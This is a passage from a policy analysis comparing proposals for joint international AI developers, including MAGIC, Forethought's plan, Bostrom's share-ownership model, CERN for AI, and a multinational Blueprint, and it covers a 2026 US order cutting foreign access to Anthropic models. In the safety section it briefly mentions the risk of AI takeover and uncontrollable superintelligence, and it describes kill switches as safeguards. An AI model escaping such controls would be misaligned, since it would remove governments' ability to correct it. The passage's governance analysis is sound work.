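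The plan is inconsistent about outside labs. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, but in the detailed version they agree only to stop training frontier models "for AI R&D", meaning models that could do AI research themselves. The draft treaty, the most precise of the three, describes a licensing system. Anyone in a member country who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP needs the project's approval and must accept oversight to verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

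Under the treaty text, a private lab could keep developing frontier AI as long as its models performed poorly at one particular task. The compute threshold is also high, at 50 times GPT-4's training compute and a thousand times MAGIC's cap. Reaching it would take a million H100s about a month. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

Countries that did not join would still benefit if they stayed in good standing by not training models above the threshold without permission and not attacking members, for example through hacking. Forethought's proposal offers them a share of the profits, access to some of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The Frontier AI Collaborative proposal also uses access as a reward, but Forethought's penalty is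 much heavier.

### A ban on the most dangerous capabilities only

MacAskill defends a narrower restriction in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He writes that most proposals for a joint project, including his own, would stop outside labs from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous ones. He would let only the project carry out large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

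He puts AI research first because once AI can do all of it, each generation of models helps build the next, and progress could become extremely fast. People might then have very little time between systems they can easily control and ones they can't. AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis or finding agreements between rival states would help governments cope, and he wants them to encourage it with grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments.

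Such a rule could require companies to get permission for every training run above the threshold, as in the draft treaty, or it could forbid anyone to make a large model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. Forethought calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Either would suit private labs better than MAGIC, because the labs could continue cutting-edge work and sell the results. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race.

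It is unclear whether anyone can train a frontier model that is bad at AI research, and a reader of the newsletter asked how MacAskill would draw the line. AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, and customers want models that are good at all of those. MacAskill acknowledges that a third party could also train a permitted model a little further until it had the forbidden skill.

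He answers that the law forbids financial fraud without defining every form of it, and that only a handful of companies could afford such large training runs. Regulators could audit models during training and place staff inside the companies. That might well deter companies from deliberately breaking the rule. It would do less about a model that picked up the skill by accident, and prosecution afterwards, as with fraud, would come too late if progress had already sped up.

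### Power and safety under a monopoly

The main argument for a full ban is that a project without rivals can slow down. A lab with rivals may lose to one of them if it pauses to fix a safety problem. MacAskill thinks that even a few pauses of several months each could be hugely valuable.

That depends on having no close rival abroad. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Shutting every other American lab would not by itself widen that lead, and one or two long pauses could use it up. In theory, MAGIC avoids this problem because it assumes that China joins. Belfield's partnership excludes China and relies on chip controls to keep it behind.

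A joint project can also be as dangerous as a private one. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, it makes little difference whether the developer answers to shareholders or to governments. Forethought lists bureaucratic incompetence leading to an AI takeover among the drawbacks. To address this risk, MAGIC would stop building until it had proof of safety. The Intelsat plan calls for larger training runs from early on, with superintelligence as the eventual goal. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI, and would "gladly trade" an earlier AGI for more control over how it is built. That trade is risky because it depends on the quality of the people in charge.

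Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single one. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although this would make it somewhat less secure. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) look to the biological laboratories that handle the deadliest germs for lessons in governing such a facility and preventing leaks.

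A single project also raises concerns about concentrated power. Belfield describes the partnership as a further concentration "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and says it would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. Forethought goes further and considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. MacAskill's safeguards against this include giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres, and giving each country a piece of the encrypted model weights. These measures could stop the United States from seizing the project, but they wouldn't protect people outside the founding countries if the founders agreed among themselves.

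### Bostrom's corporate alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes starting from existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Elites with money in the company would then have a reason to oppose its seizure, and foreign governments would have slightly less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

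Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation, because an American government project would leave out 95.8 percent of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and Bostrom is comparing share ownership with the least generous alternative. MacAskill's plan would reserve a tenth of the equity for all countries in good standing, including those whose citizens are too poor to buy shares.

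A private company could also hold the exclusive right to develop AGI. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, but describes how the United States could create a monopoly if it wanted one. It could outlaw unlicensed AGI projects, give a single company a licence, and press other countries to ban their own projects. Every other lab would then be in the same position as under MAGIC.

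Bostrom also points out that setting up a CERN or an Intelsat for AGI would not remove its competitors, which is true of every design here. The Soviet Union responded to the original Intelsat with its own network, Intersputnik. A joint project would become a monopoly only if all the capable states also agreed to close their national projects and ban private ones, and Bostrom doubts that they would. If they did agree, he thinks they might accept a widely owned company just as readily, though he allows that this may be wrong. I find that less convincing, because China could more easily explain closing its labs for a treaty organisation than for an American corporation.

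### A joint project after a general halt

Two recent papers propose a halt before any joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, would restrict training and research that lead towards superintelligence, but not specialised applications such as medical diagnosis. A globally monitored development project could come later. Until then, no joint project would have a head start, and private labs would face the limits whether or not such a project ever opened.

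Finke recommends that a halt of this kind last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. One possible condition is that a global AI project exists to do the work. Finke objects that such a project could become more powerful than any single state that signed the agreement.

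## Proposals for a multinational developer alongside private labs, 2024 to 2026

A ban on outside development would need the consent of the United States, where most of the leading labs are. Other governments could instead fund a competitor without restricting the labs. The first such plans with cost estimates came from Europe.

In November 2023, CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association of robotics companies and laboratories, asked for roughly €100 billion in public money for 2024 to 2029. Their *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) aimed to give Europeans, by the end of the decade, trustworthy alternatives to the generative AI made elsewhere. The money, about twelve times CERN's annual budget each year, would pay for a laboratory and network much like those in CLAIRE's 2018 vision. EU countries and associated countries such as the UK would contribute, and the two groups also wanted to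 invite Canada, Japan and possibly the United States.

CLAIRE and euRobotics did not ask for limits on foreign labs. Their two-page proposal doesn't divide the €100 billion among chips, staff and research. Hoos gave a figure a tenth as large in his Humboldt Foundation interview, which suggests that neither number came from a detailed budget.

### The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory

*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, put the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years. This included €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI chips, €11.5 billion for networking and buildings, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff. Juijn and colleagues thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026. The machine would have had the computing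 power of about a million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Juijn and colleagues proposed three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, rather than trying to beat American companies at their own methods. They argued that private labs mostly copy one another, so a public laboratory could add more by trying something else. If none of the programmes worked, Europe could still rent out the chips.

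In a second report from the Centre, *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose letting companies invest at the start, or pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Companies would advise the laboratory but not run it. A board of national representatives would appoint the director and approve the most important releases, with votes partly weighted by each country's investment. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, add that participating companies and countries could receive dividends. It's uncertain how much companies would pay for a laboratory they can't control, although early access to its models might be enough to persuade them.

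Petropoulos and colleagues also address when a model is too dangerous to publish, a question LAION left open. The laboratory would at first release its models openly. Once a model became too risky for that, vetted companies could license the weights and sell services based on them. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access itself through a new product team, which would make it much like a private lab with governments on its board. The report leaves the exact thresholds to a later safety framework, which would build on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

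Private labs might also supply some of the models the laboratory starts from. If companies published weights close to the frontier, Juijn and colleagues would have the laboratory improve those models, because they thought building everything from scratch would be wasteful.

Ordinary research would take place at universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams would do sensitive work at a secure site, which should be able to stop criminal gangs and most routine operations by the best state hackers. That standard is a little low for a frontier laboratory, because a rival state might well make stealing its models a top priority. The 2024 report accepts that security might have to be stronger later.

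The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to the non-sensitive work. The laboratory could turn away a company based in a full-member country if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government, but the company could still develop frontier AI elsewhere.

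### Dependency or weakness

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., November 2025) proposes a project that would reach well beyond Europe. Its 29 authors include Bengio, who had co-written the Frontier AI Collaborative proposal, and Hoos. None of them lists a frontier lab as an employer.

They address what they call "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power but too little of it to keep developing frontier AI alone. Such a country, they argue, faces a choice between two kinds of vulnerability:

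- **Dependency:** it buys American or Chinese AI, and the supplier's government can then restrict the service, withhold the best models, copy sensitive data or demand worse terms of trade.
- **Weakness:** it avoids foreign AI and falls behind economically and militarily.

Abecassis and colleagues think a joint developer is the only affordable option, because national champions such as France's Mistral would duplicate one another's spending and stay behind the frontier.

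Seven months later, the US government gave them an example of dependency when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

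The order targeted foreign users and cut them off. This is weak evidence that Washington will exploit its position against allies, because the interruption lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic understood the reason to be a suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards. It is much better evidence that a foreign customer, even one in an allied country, can lose a model within hours and have no say. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet a British MP complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

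European politicians and researchers agreed that this was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, a plan close to the Blueprint's. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth a race. The Decoder reported that Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argued that sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency.

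AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that European leaders could have negotiated guaranteed early access to American models. The guarantee would have had to come from the US government, because Anthropic had to obey the export control order whatever it had promised its customers.

Downloading an open-weight model is a cheaper protection, because nobody can remotely switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. Abecassis and colleagues concede that this may be adequate for many commercial uses, and that some open models trail the frontier by only three months in certain capabilities. But they object that licences can restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military applications. They also expect security agencies to press companies not to publish the most capable models, which would widen the gap. The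 second objection seems stronger, particularly after the Fable order. France's AI and digital council (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) made a similar point in June 2026 in *Dependence Day?*, which warns that AI could turn from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource controlled by a few actors.

### What the members would share

The economic case for a joint developer is that countries can split the cost of training a model. That cost does not depend on how many people use the model, so ten countries that train one together can each pay a tenth. The cost of running the model grows with use, and each country can pay for its own use.

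The members would also pool researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that, of the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as their field on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They hope to "call home" many of those who have left. The figure of 87 overstates the available talent, because it includes people born abroad who have spent their whole careers in California and people from countries that might never join. Good salaries and a public mission would attract some of them, but private labs can also raise their offers.

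Pooling data would help less, since most of the text that labs train on is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write and check examples, and the members could split that cost. Some companies might also share their data in return for better terms of access.

Founding members of the partnership could contribute money, chips, data or staff, while other countries could join as research partners with fewer rights. There would be a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, so that researchers could work in large groups. A director would run the partnership day to day under the members' oversight.

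The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. For illustration, Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing, with rights either shared equally or scaled to each member's contribution. Firms in member countries would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, which they could train further for particular industries and build products on, much as transport companies use public roads instead of building their own.

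This would be a good deal for most companies, though possibly a bad one for Mistral, which would face a subsidised competitor at home. Mistral could become a contractor or a customer, or carry on alone. The Blueprint would restrict neither Mistral nor American labs. It proposes that the partnership compete on reliability, especially in industries that need to trust a system before they use it widely, and expresses hope that private labs will adopt some of the partnership's practices to keep their researchers.

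Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to be useful. Even a slower project would train engineers, build data centres and give its members more weight in negotiations. But they say that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the dangers of dependency and weakness.

### Can a public developer keep up?

The Blueprint counts computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. Its totals for October 2025 are 79,000 in the G7 countries other than the United States, 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These totals must be far too low, because the American figure is smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone two months later. The proportions are probably more accurate. Nolan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the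 world's AI computing power, the same share the Blueprint gives them.

If the six other G7 countries did have 79,000 H100s and devoted all of them to one model, the chips would perform about 2.7×10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed. That is about 13 times GPT-4's training compute. If the leading labs' training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would have passed that level less than two years after GPT-4.

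The real result would be worse because the chips are scattered across three continents. Chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and Juijn and colleagues warn that spreading them widely makes this much less efficient, so they wanted no more than five campuses. The Blueprint is more hopeful about training across borders, but it also counts on new machines. It expected five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips.

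Their cost projections look more encouraging:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The training figures start from an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 and grow 2.4-fold a year, in line with the trend from 2016 to 2024. A group of rich countries could afford $6.6 billion, which is well under half of what CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted to spend each year.

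But these figures cover a single run and exclude salaries, and a leading lab may carry out several large runs in a year, along with many failed experiments. At the same growth rate, a single run would cost $38 billion in 2030. Abecassis and colleagues admit that the estimates are unreliable. They note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 to $10 billion by 2026, while their own estimate for that year is $1.15 billion.

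The Blueprint's cost projections for clusters already look too low. The $35 billion Anthropic-Amazon data centre costs far more than the Blueprint's figure for 2028, although some of that money presumably pays for buildings and power. Together, American companies were on course to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

According to the proposal, the partnership doesn't have to match this spending. It could focus on new algorithms, such as those for reasoning, and on making models more trustworthy. The proposal cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money, and Meta, which had plenty of chips but seems to have struggled for lack of leading researchers. A public developer also would not have to reserve chips for hundreds of millions of customers, as OpenAI does, unless its members asked it to run the models for them.

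This shows that a small developer can follow closely, but not that it can keep pace for long. DeepSeek and Mistral were still behind. If the partnership found a better method and published it, a private lab could use it on ten times as many chips. The partnership could keep the method secret instead, but it would then give up some of the openness that is supposed to attract researchers. The most likely result is a good model some way behind the best ones. That would be enough to keep hospitals and ministries running through a cut-off, but not to prevent the military gap that the authors fear, especially if the leading labs' AI speeds up their own research.

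The partnership would also still depend on the United States for hardware, because, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, getting enough computing power in practice means using American chips. The US government could restrict those too, but chips Europe had already installed would keep working, and Petropoulos and colleagues estimate their average life at four years. A country would therefore have years to respond to a cut-off, rather than the hours Anthropic's customers had.

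### What Europe has set up

Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, took up the idea of a CERN for AI in 2024, and said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she had launched it. What followed was mostly computers and grants:

- **AI Factories** give start-ups and academics access to public supercomputers. The EU limits spending on computers to €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 GB200 superchips, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs.
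- **AI Gigafactories** are the much larger sites that the Blueprint relies on. The EU's InvestAI initiative is meant to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for these, according to the Centre for Future Generations. By June 2026 the EU had scaled down its plans for them, as AI Frontiers noted.
- **RAISE**, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, supports the use of AI in research. The Centre for Future Generations thought that, with the right design, it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI.

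On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Fable order, the Commission also proposed laws to support European chips and cloud computing and to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, with no confirmed source for the money. Even the full amount would come to about $49 billion a year for chips, cloud services, data centres and software combined, roughly a sixth of what American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025.

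None of these schemes creates a joint developer of frontier AI. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" by comparing its gigafactories and science funding to a CERN for AI. They write that the real CERN is based on a treaty, has purely public funding that lasts for decades, and is independent of industry and of any single government. It also has one main site, where scientists from all the member countries work for a time before going home. Each country sends a scientist and a political delegate to its governing council. The Commission's programmes offer several computing sites and a few years of research grants.

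Hoos and Irgens are right about the name, but the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would fail their test too. It would take money from companies, could give the Commission a tie-breaking vote, and would not be founded on a treaty. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal form for research partnerships with companies, because the one that runs Europe's supercomputers was operating ten months after it was proposed, while a treaty organisation usually takes years. A treaty would give the laboratory a more secure budget, but at the Blueprint's growth rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise almost sixfold during every two years of negotiation.
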